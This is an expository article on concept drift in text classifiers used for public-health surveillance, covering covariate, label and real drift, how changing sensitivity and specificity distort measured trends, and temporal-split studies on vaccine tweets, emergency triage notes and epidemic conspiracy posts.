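# Concept drift in text classifiers used for public-health surveillance: detection, adaptation and the effect on measured trends

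## Text classifiers in public-health surveillance and the kinds of drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the data to which people apply a trained model. In public-health surveillance, the model is often a text classifier, which sorts social media posts, clinical notes or other texts into a few categories. Researchers count the texts in each category every week and treat the counts as a sign of how many people are ill, worried or opposed to a vaccine. The classifier learns from the texts of one period but runs on later ones, when the topics, vocabulary, writers and amount of illness may have changed. Its errors can change too, so the measured share of texts in a category may rise or fall when health has not changed, or stay flat when it has.

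### From posts to a trend line

In most studies of this kind, researchers collect texts, have people label some of them, train a classifier on the labels and run it on the rest. Müller and Salathé (2019) set out this workflow in *Crowdbreaks*, a paper on their platform for tracking health trends on Twitter. Müller and Salathé (2020) followed it for tweets about vaccines in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, and the choices they made show where drift can enter.

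Collection came first. Twitter's streaming interface accepted a list of keywords and returned new posts that contained at least one of them. The list had ten entries, among them "vaccine", "vaxxed", "unvaccinated" and the misspelling "vacine", and between July 2017 and October 2020 it brought in 57.5 million English tweets, 39.7 million of them retweets. Everything downstream inherits this choice. Someone who writes only about "the jab" never enters the data, and if more people start writing that way the stream changes without any change in opinion. (With clinical notes the source, say one hospital's emergency department, plays the part of the keyword list.)

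Annotators, nearly all of them paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, then labelled a random sample of the tweets by the author's attitude to vaccines (negative, neutral or positive). At least three people labelled each tweet. The researchers used the majority label and excluded tweets on which fewer than two thirds of the annotators agreed. The labelled set contained 11,893 of the 57.5 million tweets collected and was 46% positive, 36% neutral and 18% negative.

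A classifier learns from these examples which words and phrases go with which label. Müller and Salathé trained two kinds: FastText, a light model that treats a text as a bag of words, and BERT, a larger neural network already trained on a large amount of general English before it is given any labelled tweets. In an ordinary study the researchers would stop training there, publish the model and use it to label all later tweets. A classifier that is trained once and then applied unchanged is called a frozen classifier. Its users seldom check its later output against human judgement, because it was built to avoid more labelling.

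The last step converts labels into a trend. The vaccine study scored a positive tweet as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, and plotted the weekly mean, so a week with 50% positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative tweets gets 0.3. The 2019 platform used a different index, the positive share of non-neutral tweets, smoothed over a month and rescaled by its own mean and standard deviation. That index rose after August 2018 and stayed up until the series ended in January 2019. Twitter users may have become more positive about vaccines, or the mix of tweets may have changed in a way that the classifier, which had learned from an earlier study's labels, handled differently. Müller and Salathé left the cause open, and the index alone could not have identified it.

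### A term with two senses

The phrase "concept drift" goes back at least to Schlimmer and Granger (1986), whose *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* described STAGGER, a program that learned rules from a sequence of examples. Most earlier work had assumed that the concept being learned does not change. As examples of change, they described a fox that must revise its idea of a rabbit as the rabbit's coat turns from brown to white, and a volcanic eruption after which the old signs of rain may no longer predict it. They also pointed out that a failed prediction may be ordinary noise or the first sign that the concept is changing, a practical difficulty that anyone who monitors a classifier still faces.

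Ten years later, Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, built programs that kept a window of recent examples and stored old rules in case they became useful again. They attributed drift to changes in hidden context, the conditions that a learner cannot observe but that determine what the observable features mean. For example, "mild weather" refers to different temperatures in Siberia and Central Africa. The season, the news and the state of an epidemic are all hidden context for a classifier that receives only the words of a post.

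The modern definition is statistical. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift between two times as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, go a step further and define the concept itself as that joint distribution. For texts, concept drift occurs between dates *t* and *u* when

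P*ₜ*(text, label) ≠ P*ᵤ*(text, label).

P*ₜ*(text, label) is the probability that a post drawn at random from the stream at date *t* has this wording and truly belongs to this class. Any change in what people write, or in what the writing truly indicates, counts as drift.

The term also has a narrower sense, a change only in the relation between texts and labels. Gama and colleagues use both senses in their survey. They begin with the narrow one, then a few pages later formally define concept drift as a change in the joint distribution, with a footnote saying that "real" concept drift is one type among several. "Virtual drift", the usual name for the other types, has even less consistent uses. The same survey lists two that contradict each other, one for changes that move the boundary between classes and another for changes that leave the target concept alone. Here "concept drift" has the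 broad sense, as in recent work such as Khan and Sadaoui's *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), and the narrower changes have their own names.

### Covariate shift, label shift and real drift

The names come from two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

P(text, label) = P(text) × P(label | text)

P(text, label) = P(label) × P(text | label)

Both are always true. They differ in which quantity one can suppose to stay fixed while the other moves.

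Covariate shift is a change in P(text) while P(label | text) stays the same. In a vaccine stream this happens when new topics arrive. For example, most posts before 2020 might concern measles, flu shots and school requirements, and then trials of COVID-19 vaccines fill the stream. An annotator would still label every old post as before, but the classifier can make more errors because it was trained on few or no examples of the new topics and has to rely on words it learned from other topics. Covariate shift can also come from a change in who writes, for instance when younger users leave a platform.

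Under label shift, P(label) changes but P(text | label) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that is trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and flags 5% of patients in January. More people are ill, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. The equivalent for text is a flu season in which more people post about fever, but feverish people describe it in the same words as before.

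Real drift is a change in P(label | text) because the same words now deserve a different label. For a classifier that looks for signs of depression, "I've been isolated for two weeks" would probably have been a sign of loneliness in 2019, but in April 2020 it was more likely to report a quarantine. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) compared numerical representations of words learned from pandemic tweets with others learned from earlier tweets to find the words whose use had shifted. Linguists call this semantic shift and often study it over decades, but *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found it within weeks, and even within hours. Real drift can also occur without a change in language, as when a new strain of a disease makes the same symptoms point to a different illness, an example from Khan and Sadaoui.

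The three kinds of drift overlap, because P(label | text) can also change under label shift. Suppose that 20% of people with flu, and 2% of people without it, post that they cannot stop coughing. If 1% of users have flu, about 9% of the coughing posts come from people with flu. If 10% have it, about 53% do. The best guess about the same post changes from "probably not flu" to "probably flu", even though people with and without flu write as they did before. Here, such a change counts as label shift, and real drift means that a text deserves a different label for some reason other than a change in how common the class is. When the text alone determines the label, label shift is also covariate shift. For example, a tweet's text usually shows whether it is hostile to vaccines, so a pure rise in the number of hostile tweets is both.

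The distinctions between kinds of drift blur, but they matter mainly because every method that corrects a classifier without fresh labels has to assume one kind. Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible without some assumption about how the joint distribution changes. Gama and colleagues note that real drift can happen while P(text) stays the same. The incoming posts then look entirely normal, and only new human labels would expose the change.

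Müller and Salathé consider the kinds of drift very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to tell apart in practice, and treat them as a single effect. Garcia and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on drifting text streams and found only one dataset with labels for where the drift occurred. That dataset covered changes of sentiment during a soccer match. So when a study attributes a loss of accuracy to one particular kind of drift, the attribution is usually an informed guess.

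### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also differs in pace. Webb and colleagues treat a stream as a series of stable periods with transitions between them, and choose a distance function to measure how much the distribution differs between two dates. Drift is abrupt if the transition is shorter than a limit set by the analyst. A week might be abrupt for vaccine opinion but slow for an outbreak of food poisoning. Drift is gradual if the distribution never moves more than a small amount within any short interval. A slow drift can still end up further from its starting point than a sudden one. The start of a pandemic is a clear example of abrupt drift in health data, while the vocabulary of a long argument about vaccine mandates would more likely change gradually.

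In recurring drift, an earlier distribution comes back. Posts about flu and hay fever, for example, return every year. If a classifier's training texts all date from April to September, its first December will look like drift, even though a full year of examples would have covered it. Müller and Salathé mention seasons for this reason, and each of their training windows spanned 360 days.

Gama and colleagues do not count outliers, which are one-off deviations that require no adaptation, as drift. Webb and colleagues use the term blip drift for a short run of texts that all come from the same temporary distribution, and give the online sales day Cyber Monday as an example. A weekend of jokes about a celebrity's flu shot would be blip drift, and retraining a classifier on them could well make it less accurate once the jokes stop.

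### Changes in the classifier and in the labels

If a classifier is frozen, a jump in its output must come from a change in the input. Lipton and colleagues apply this reasoning to their pneumonia detector. The model is the same in January as in August, so the rise in its output from 0.1% to 5% must reflect different X-rays. The inference fails if somebody retrains the classifier, edits the code that cleans the text, or relies on a commercial model that its provider updates. The same post can then get one label in April and another in May. This is a change in the measuring instrument, not concept drift, which concerns the texts and their true labels.

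Human labels can also drift. New instructions, different workers or fatigue may change the label a post receives even though the correct label stays the same, and when accuracy is measured against those labels, the result looks exactly like real drift. Müller and Salathé tracked agreement among their annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It rose from 0.37 in the earliest training data to almost 0.45, then fell to 0.36 by mid-2020. They suggest that either annotation got worse or tweets became harder to read, and lean towards the second explanation. One partial check is to include old posts in a new labelling batch. If annotators now label the old posts differently, the labelling has probably changed, though people who read a 2019 post with 2020 in mind may also misread it.

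### Measuring a classifier's errors

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 posts into "anti-vaccine" and "other", and careful human readers determine the correct label for each post. The counts here are invented.

| | Classifier: anti-vaccine | Classifier: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly anti-vaccine | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly other | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of anti-vaccine posts that the classifier finds, in this example 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the proportion of other posts that it correctly leaves out, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The true share of anti-vaccine posts is 10%, but the chart would show the measured share, 12.5%.

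Studies of drift more often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of the classes. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and sensitivity, which is low if either is low. Precision for the anti-vaccine class is the proportion of posts labelled anti-vaccine that are labelled correctly, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The F1 score is 0.71 for the anti-vaccine class and 0.96 for the other, so macro-F1 is 0.84. A rare class counts as much as a common one in this average. A useless classifier that put every post in "other" would be right 90% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

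Müller and Salathé compute macro F1 by averaging the F1 scores of the classes. Some papers instead average precision and sensitivity over the classes first, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two formulas differ by only 0.003 in this table, but Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the gap can reach 0.5 and that the formulas can rank the same classifiers differently.

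The measures also respond differently to drift. Lipton and colleagues prove that under pure label shift a fixed classifier keeps the same rate of each output within each true class, so with two classes its sensitivity and specificity do not change. Precision and macro-F1 still change with the class shares. If the true share of anti-vaccine posts falls from 10% to 1% while sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 95%, precision drops from 64% to 14% and macro-F1 from 0.84 to 0.61. Among 10,000 posts, the classifier now correctly flags 80 of the 100 anti-vaccine posts and wrongly flags 495 others. Comparing macro-F1 between two dates therefore also requires the class shares, since the score can fall just because a class has become rarer.

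## How a change in classifier errors becomes a false trend

A trend line plots the measured share, which depends on the true share and on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. A change in any of the three moves the line, and a reader cannot tell from the chart which one changed.

### The measured share

Some of the posts that a classifier flags belong to the class. It finds them at a rate equal to its sensitivity. The rest do not belong, and it flags those at a rate of 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives

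measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Epidemiologists have long used this identity for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in one line from the law of total probability, and the derivation applies equally to text classifiers.

Suppose 20% of vaccine posts are negative, meaning hostile to vaccines, and a classifier identifies them with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95. In a month with 10,000 posts, 2,000 are negative. The classifier finds 1,600 of them, misses 400, and wrongly flags 400 of the 8,000 other posts. Because the misses and false alarms cancel, it flags 2,000 posts in total, which gives the correct share of 20% even though a fifth of the flagged posts are not negative.

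The errors cancel only at this true share. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that the error of a simple count is a linear function of the true share, so it changes sign as the share passes this point. At a true share of 10%, the same error rates gave the 12.5% in the earlier table, and at 40% they would give 35%.

### Constant errors shrink a real change

Rearranging the identity puts the true share in one place:

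measured share = (1 − specificity) + true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the classifier's error rates stay the same, the first term is constant and cancels when one month is subtracted from another. The measured change is then the real change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.75. A rise in negative posts from 20% to 28% is measured as a rise from 20% to 26%, which is in the right direction but too small. The factor is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags posts in the class no more often than other posts, in which case the measured share would stay flat whatever people wrote.

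Weak classifiers greatly shrink measured differences between groups of texts. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give an example in which a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95 measures a true difference of 8 percentage points as 3.6. They also tested a classifier for 19 human values, such as security and achievement, on 14,569 expert-labelled sentences from news articles and party manifestos originally written in nine languages. With thresholds set to match the annotators' overall counts, the measured differences between languages were 58% of their true size on average.

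Differences between manifestos and news, however, kept 96% of their size, more than the formula predicts for a classifier of that quality, because the classifier made errors at different rates in the two genres. For the value "universalism: concern", it wrongly flagged 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked the value but only 2.8% of such news sentences. The extra false alarms in manifestos inflated the difference by about as much as the general shrinkage reduced it. Yeste and Rosso warn that these effects may not cancel out in another corpus. Error rates can also differ in this way between two years of a health data stream.

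### Changing errors add a change of their own

When the error rates move as well, the change in the measured share has three parts:

change in measured share = change in true share × (new sensitivity + new specificity − 1)
+ old true share × change in sensitivity
− (1 − old true share) × change in specificity.

Only the top line concerns opinion or illness. The other two would move the chart even if nobody's opinions or health changed. National statistical offices have the same worry about their own classifiers. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) notes that concept drift may increase the bias further.

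Suppose that opponents of vaccines take up new slang and the classifier's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60, while its specificity stays at 0.95.

| | True share | Sensitivity | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.80 | 20% |
| Same opinion, lower sensitivity | 20% | 0.60 | 16% |
| More negative posts, lower sensitivity | 28% | 0.60 | 20.4% |
| More negative posts, same sensitivity | 28% | 0.80 | 26% |

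If opinion has not changed, the classifier now finds 1,200 of the 2,000 negative posts and still wrongly flags 400 others. The measured share of negative posts falls by four percentage points, and a health department might conclude that hostility to vaccines is easing.

If the true share has meanwhile risen to 28%, the classifier finds 1,680 of the 2,800 hostile posts and wrongly flags 360 others, for a total of 2,040. The chart therefore shows an increase of 40 posts a month when the true increase is 800. In the formula, the real rise adds 4.4 percentage points to the measured share and the lost sensitivity subtracts 4.0. With any true share below about 27%, the chart would have shown a fall.

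### Rare classes

If the true share is p, written as a fraction, losing one percentage point of specificity raises the measured share by 1 − p points, while losing one point of sensitivity lowers it by p points. At a true share of 20%, the loss of specificity therefore has four times the effect. At 2% it has 49 times the effect, and many surveillance targets, such as people reporting a side effect they have had themselves, are about that rare.

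Suppose 2% of posts truly belong to the class, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Among 10,000 posts, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 in the class and wrongly flags 490 others, so the measured share is 6.5% and about three quarters of the flagged posts are false positives. If specificity falls to 0.93, false positives rise to 686 and the measured share rises to about 8.5%, an increase of 30% with no change in health. A real doubling of the true share to 4%, at the original error rates, would have raised the measured share only to 8.0%. A fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 would lower the measured share only from 6.5% to 6.1%.

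Specificity can fall by this much even if the classifier's error rate on each type of post stays the same. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag 8% of news posts about side effects and 2% of all other posts outside the class. If news makes up half of the posts outside the class, the overall false-positive rate is 5%. If a press scare raises that share to five sixths, the rate rises to 7% and specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The chart would then show a rise in side effects that consists entirely of misclassified news posts.

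Medical testing has the same difficulty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the identity implies a true prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) makes the same point about COVID-19 antibody surveys, many of which reported low prevalence without adjusting for the test's errors.

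### Macro-F1 does not give the direction

The measured share is too high when false alarms outnumber misses and too low when misses outnumber false alarms. Its bias is the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of posts. F1 uses their sum:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses).

Macro-F1 can fall by the same amount whether the measured share is about to drop or jump, because the F1 score of each class has the sum of false positives and false negatives in its denominator. In the vaccine example, the true share stays at 20% and macro-F1 starts at 0.88. When sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60, macro-F1 drops to 0.80 and the measured share is 16%. If specificity had fallen to 0.87 instead, macro-F1 would also have dropped to 0.80, but the measured share would have been 26.4%.

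Yeste and Rosso found the same thing without any drift, by changing only the threshold, the score above which the classifier assigns a label. A single threshold, tuned for macro-F1, scored 0.335 and counted 28% too many mentions of values. A set of thresholds, chosen so that the classifier labelled each value as often as the annotators had, scored 0.336 and came within 1% of the correct total. With the default threshold of 0.5, the total was 39% too low. Tuning for F1 raises counts because F1 ignores sentences that the classifier correctly leaves unlabelled, so the best F1 for a rare class comes from labelling generously. Readers of a study that reports only macro-F1 therefore cannot tell whether its trend line is too high or too low, or which way it will move when the errors change.

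### More posts do not remove the bias

Researchers sometimes trust a trend because it rests on millions of posts. Daughton and Paul (2021), in *A bootstrapping approach to social media quantification*, worked out why this is a mistake. They treat the measured share as an estimate of the true share and derive its two sources of error. The bias is the identity minus the true share:

bias = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity) − true share.

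The variance, which describes the random scatter from one sample of posts to the next, is

variance = measured share × (1 − measured share) / number of posts.

Collecting more posts reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias, so the estimate converges on the wrong value. With sensitivity at 0.60 and a true share of 20%, the usual 95% interval for 1,000 posts is 16% plus or minus 2.3 points, which already excludes the true share. For 100,000 posts, the interval narrows to 16% plus or minus 0.23 points. With only 100 posts, it would run from about 9% to 23% and include the true share.

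Daughton and Paul also show that a classifier no better than chance can be unbiased. If a classifier flags 20% of posts at random, its estimate is correct when the true share is 20%, but it stays at 20% when the true share changes. Estimating the share accurately at validation is therefore no evidence that a classifier can track changes in it.

Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used a large language model to classify 17.7 million German tweets by whether they portrayed an opponent as an enemy. The 95% interval for the share that did was ±0.02 percentage points when they counted only sampling error. It was ±2.5 points, more than a hundred times as wide, once they allowed for the model's mistakes, which they measured on 1,000 tweets they had labelled themselves.

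Pournaki and Olbrich reuse the same 1,000 labels for every month of their series, from April 2021 to July 2023, and state that this assumes constant errors. Their results give some reason to doubt that assumption. The model overstated the share of such tweets by 7.9 points among accounts that they could not place on the political left or right, compared with 1.5 points for the whole corpus. If these accounts became more or less active over that period, the average error would have changed too.

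### Intervals that allow for classifier errors

Analysts usually put an interval around a share by bootstrapping. They draw many new samples of the same size from the classified posts, with repeats allowed, and compute the share in each. The interval spans the middle 95% of these shares. The method treats the classifier's labels as correct.

After drawing a post, Daughton and Paul also draw its label at random, using the classifier's predictive values, which are the chances that a flagged post and an unflagged post truly belong to the class. In the vaccine example, a flagged post would count as negative with probability 0.80, and an unflagged one with probability 0.05, since 400 of the 8,000 unflagged posts were misses. The results then vary with the classifier's mistakes as well as with the choice of posts. Daughton and Paul estimate the predictive values by cross-validation, repeatedly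 training on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest. In an extended version, they draw the predictive values from a distribution, because a small labelled set gives imprecise estimates of them.

The tests used simple word-based classifiers on 10,000 tweets about flu vaccination, 1,017 tweets about flu infection, 50,000 film reviews and a large set of Yelp reviews. The task was to estimate the share of positive cases per month, week, film or business. On the flu infection tweets, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true share 85% of the time at the best threshold and 65% at a poor one. On the flu vaccination tweets, where the classifier made more mistakes, this fell to 20% at worst. The adjusted intervals were wider and generally contained the true share about 95% of the time. The extended version did better still on the film reviews and the vaccination tweets, though its intervals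 were sometimes wider than necessary.

Daughton and Paul ran the vaccination classifier on about a million tweets from 2017 and correlated the monthly shares with flu vaccination figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Adjusted and unadjusted shares gave similar correlations because, with fixed predictive values, the adjusted share is on average a linear function of the measured share, and a linear change leaves a correlation as it was. For the same reason, the output of a classifier that halves every real change can still correlate highly with official figures.

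The method's weak point for surveillance is its assumption that the predictive values stay as they were in the training data. Precision, the predictive value of a flagged post, changes with the true share even when sensitivity and specificity do not. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, made this objection to an earlier version of the method and tested it on simulated data, using 90% intervals and a true share of 20%. When 33% of the training cases belonged to the class, the intervals contained the true share at least 93% of the time. When 67% did, the estimates centred on 38% or 39%, so the intervals contained the true share 22% of the time with one classifier threshold and 14% with another. Daughton and Paul later varied the class shares in their own data and still found that their method performed better than the alternatives. Tasche's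 algebra is still correct, however, so the method is safest when the share is close to its training value. Keith and O'Connor (2018), in *Uncertainty-aware generative models for inferring document class prevalence*, had already proposed intervals that are more reliable when the class share changes.

The adjustment also fails when sensitivity falls. If sensitivity drops to 0.60 and the measured share to 16%, predictive values from the old data give an adjusted estimate of 17%, although the true share is still 20%. The extended version does not help much, because the uncertainty it adds is about how the classifier performed on the old posts.

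### One equation, three unknowns

The identity gives the exact distortion for any frozen classifier and any assumed error rates, but the chart alone is not enough to recover the true share. Suppose the measured share of negative vaccine posts falls from 20% to 16% and specificity is still 0.95. If sensitivity is still 0.80, the true share has fallen to 14.7%. If sensitivity has dropped to 0.60, the true share is still 20%. If sensitivity has dropped to 0.50, the true share has risen to 24.4%.

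Estimators that correct the bias need the classifier's error rates as an input. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of epidemic surveillance, describes the standard estimator as unbiased only if those rates are constant. Given the old sensitivity of 0.80, that estimator would turn the 16% into 14.7%, which is further from the true share of 20% than the uncorrected figure. How far and how quickly sensitivity and specificity change in practice has to be measured.

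## Tests on later text: how much accuracy classifiers lose

Researchers use a temporal split to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses over time. They sort labelled texts by date, train the classifier on the earlier ones and test it on the later ones, which mimics using it on new posts without retraining. The common alternative, a random split, shuffles the texts before dividing them into training and test sets. If researchers run both on the same data, the gap between the two scores is a rough estimate of the accuracy loss from drift that the random split does not detect.

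### Why a random split hides drift

People copy, quote and lightly edit each other's posts, mostly within a few days, so a random split puts some near-copies in the training set and others in the test set. *It's about Time* (2023), a study of rumour detection on social media, found that 14% to 30% of test posts in four datasets closely resembled a training post under a random split, compared with 2% to 7% under a chronological split. Under the random split, the model made fewer errors on these near-copies, misclassifying 19 of 371 (5%), compared with 213 of the other 1,955 test posts (11%).

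Events cause the same problem even when no text is copied. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination*, give the example of a tweet complaining that vaccine passes restrict freedom of movement. Their data run from November 2020 to April 2022, and vaccine passes arrived in May 2021. The classifier labelled the tweet correctly after training on a random sample that included the later months, but wrongly after training only on the earlier tweets. With clinical notes, overlap can also arise when the same patients appear in the training and test data. *Question-answering system extracts information on injection drug use from clinical notes* describes a model built on notes from January 2022 and tested on notes from February and November 2022. The developers chose only test patients who were not in the January data.

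The size of the gap varies by subject. In *Twitter Topic Classification* (2022), macro-F1 was 4.3% lower in relative terms under a temporal split, but it did not drop for tweets about business and entrepreneurs. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), on moderating online comments, found that the gap widened as the training data aged and pandemic words appeared. The classifier trained on a random sample also did worse in the later months, which the researchers attribute to new vocabulary and new kinds of abuse. A falling score on later text can therefore partly reflect text that is harder to classify.

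*The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (2021) compares two classifiers on the same test tweets, all from the second half of the study period. One trains only on first-half tweets, and the other on an equal number drawn from both halves. Because the test tweets and the amount of training data are the same, only the age of the training data can explain a difference in accuracy.

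### Five datasets of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines

In the most direct test on health posts, Mu and colleagues used five public datasets of tweets that annotators had labelled by stance towards COVID-19 vaccination, usually in favour, against or neutral. For the chronological split, they trained on the earliest 70% of each dataset, used the next 10% to choose when to stop training, and tested on the latest 20%. The random splits had the same proportions, with the same share of each class in every part. They trained each model five times and averaged the scores.

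On the three English datasets, they compared BERT with COVID-BERT, which had further training on unlabelled tweets about the pandemic, and VAXX-BERT, which also had further training on unlabelled tweets about the vaccines. On the other two datasets, they used the multilingual models XLM-BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The table gives the change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, from the random to the chronological split.

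| Dataset | Tweets | BERT or XLM-BERT | COVID-BERT or XLM-RoBERTa | VAXX-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Nov–Dec 2020 | 2,792 | −15.9 | −10.8 | −14.7 |
| English, Jan 2020–Mar 2021 | 1,700 | −2.4 | −1.7 | −3.4 |
| English, Nov 2020–Apr 2022 | 3,101 | −1.9 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| English, French and German, Jan 2020–Mar 2021 | 17,934 | −4.8 | −2.5 | – |
| Three European languages, Nov 2020–June 2021 | 3,101 | +0.4 | −0.5 | – |

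(The paper gives the same number of tweets for two of the datasets, which may be a slip.)

Accuracy fell most on the dataset that covers the shortest time. Its tweets date from the month after the first announcement of a successful vaccine, when the news changed quickly and some topics appeared for only part of the month. On the dataset that spans 17 months, accuracy hardly fell. Calendar time is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier will lose, at least over periods this short. Some of the smaller changes may also be due to chance. The latest fifth of the 1,700-tweet dataset has only 340 tweets, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

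BERT's macro-F1 fell 15.9 points, from 79.2 under the random split to 63.3 under the chronological one, but its accuracy, the proportion of tweets labelled correctly, fell only from 79.4% to 74.5%. This gap between the measures would appear if one stance had become rare by the last weeks. If so, part of the loss is probably label shift, which the random split had removed by keeping the class shares the same in the training and test sets.

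COVID-BERT lost less accuracy than plain BERT on all three English datasets. Mu and colleagues conclude that further training on texts about the subject somewhat reduces the effect of drift. However, they do not give the dates of the tweets used for this training. If some came from the same weeks as the test tweets, the model would have had an advantage that a frozen classifier lacks.

In the same study, accuracy was higher where the training and test sets shared more vocabulary, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.64 for two measures of overlap. Those correlations are based on ten pairs of values from datasets with different languages and label sets, so they may mostly reflect which datasets were easier to classify.

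Ready-made models can lose more accuracy. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) tested existing sentiment models, without further training, on 12,279 social media posts about major events. The largest accuracy drop it reports is 23.4%, on COVID-19 posts. These models classify general sentiment, which can differ from stance. For example, a person angry at not having been vaccinated yet expresses negative sentiment but a positive stance on vaccination. The next section covers Müller and Salathé's accuracy curves for vaccine sentiment and Harrigian and Dredze's tests on depression, along with the trends they affect.

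### Emergency department notes

Classifiers lost much less accuracy on clinical text in two tests on notes from Australian hospitals. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied triage notes, the few hurried lines a nurse writes when a patient arrives at an emergency department. Diagnostic codes miss most self-harm cases, so these notes are useful for surveillance. They trained a classifier on 319,288 notes written at the Royal Melbourne Hospital between 2012 and 2017, then applied it to all 329,655 notes from the next four years with the same decision threshold and dictionary of spelling corrections.

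The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of sensitivity. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.014, the proportion of notes that concern self-harm. The classifier scored 0.84 on both held-out notes from 2012–2017 and notes from 2018–2021, so there was no visible loss over four years that included the first two of the pandemic. It scored 0.78 at a regional hospital 150 km away, where the notes described more cases of medication ingestion, a covariate shift between places.

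Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, found little loss of accuracy on later notes. In their system, a large language model screens every note, discards about 94% of them, and writes out the evidence of self-harm in the rest. A small classifier, trained only on labelled notes from 2012–2017, then makes the final decision. At one Melbourne hospital, F1 for the self-harm class was 0.827 on notes from those years and 0.823 on notes from 2018–2022. At a regional hospital it fell from 0.826 to 0.817, and quarterly scores showed no large decline at any hospital. F1 was lower, at 0.772, for a third hospital in Melbourne's western suburbs.

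The two studies share hospitals, labels and several authors, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Their agreement still suggests why some streams drift less than others. Triage nurses write for the same purpose every year, and their notes cover every patient who arrives, whatever is in the news. A stream of vaccine tweets, by contrast, depends on keywords and events, and the people writing the tweets can change.

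*dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library of the same name, tests models that predict whether an emergency incident is an immediate threat to life. The models used free-text notes from 2.57 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. Models trained only on the 2014 notes, which differed sharply from later ones, had the lowest scores on other years. However, the test added training data one year at a time, so the model with the oldest data also had the least.

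### From one epidemic to the next

A new epidemic is a severe test for a classifier, because the disease, the arguments and much of the vocabulary change at once. In *From Past Outbreaks to Future Threats*, Schlicht, Korenčić and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 English tweets from 2014 about Ebola, 2015–2016 about Zika, 2020–2021 about COVID-19 and 2022 about mpox, and labelled each by whether it supported a conspiracy theory.

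The researchers trained BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on past epidemics and tested them on later ones. They used only COVID-19 and mpox as test epidemics, because the general text first used to train these models was collected before either outbreak. For comparison, they trained models on tweets from the test epidemic. The figures here are for RoBERTa, and F1 is for the conspiracy class only.

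| Test epidemic | Training tweets | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | COVID-19 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| COVID-19 | Zika | 72.2 | 57.7 | 64.2 |
| COVID-19 | Ebola and Zika | 70.0 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Mpox | Mpox | 72.0 | 61.1 | 66.1 |
| Mpox | COVID-19 | 43.3 | 71.0 | 53.8 |
| Mpox | Ebola, Zika and COVID-19 | 57.0 | 71.4 | 63.4 |

The loss was 14 points on COVID-19 tweets, which were posted more than three years after the last Zika tweets. On mpox tweets, a model trained only on COVID-19 tweets, which ended ten months before the mpox tweets began, lost 12 points. Adding the older Ebola and Zika tweets to the training data reduced that loss to under 3 points.

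Precision and sensitivity moved in opposite directions. Models trained on earlier epidemics missed many COVID-19 conspiracy theories, while the COVID-19 model found most of the mpox ones but also flagged many posts that contained none. Schlicht and colleagues explain that COVID-19 produced so many conspiracy theories that the Ebola and Zika data contained only some of them, and that the COVID-19 model then wrongly detected familiar themes in mpox posts.

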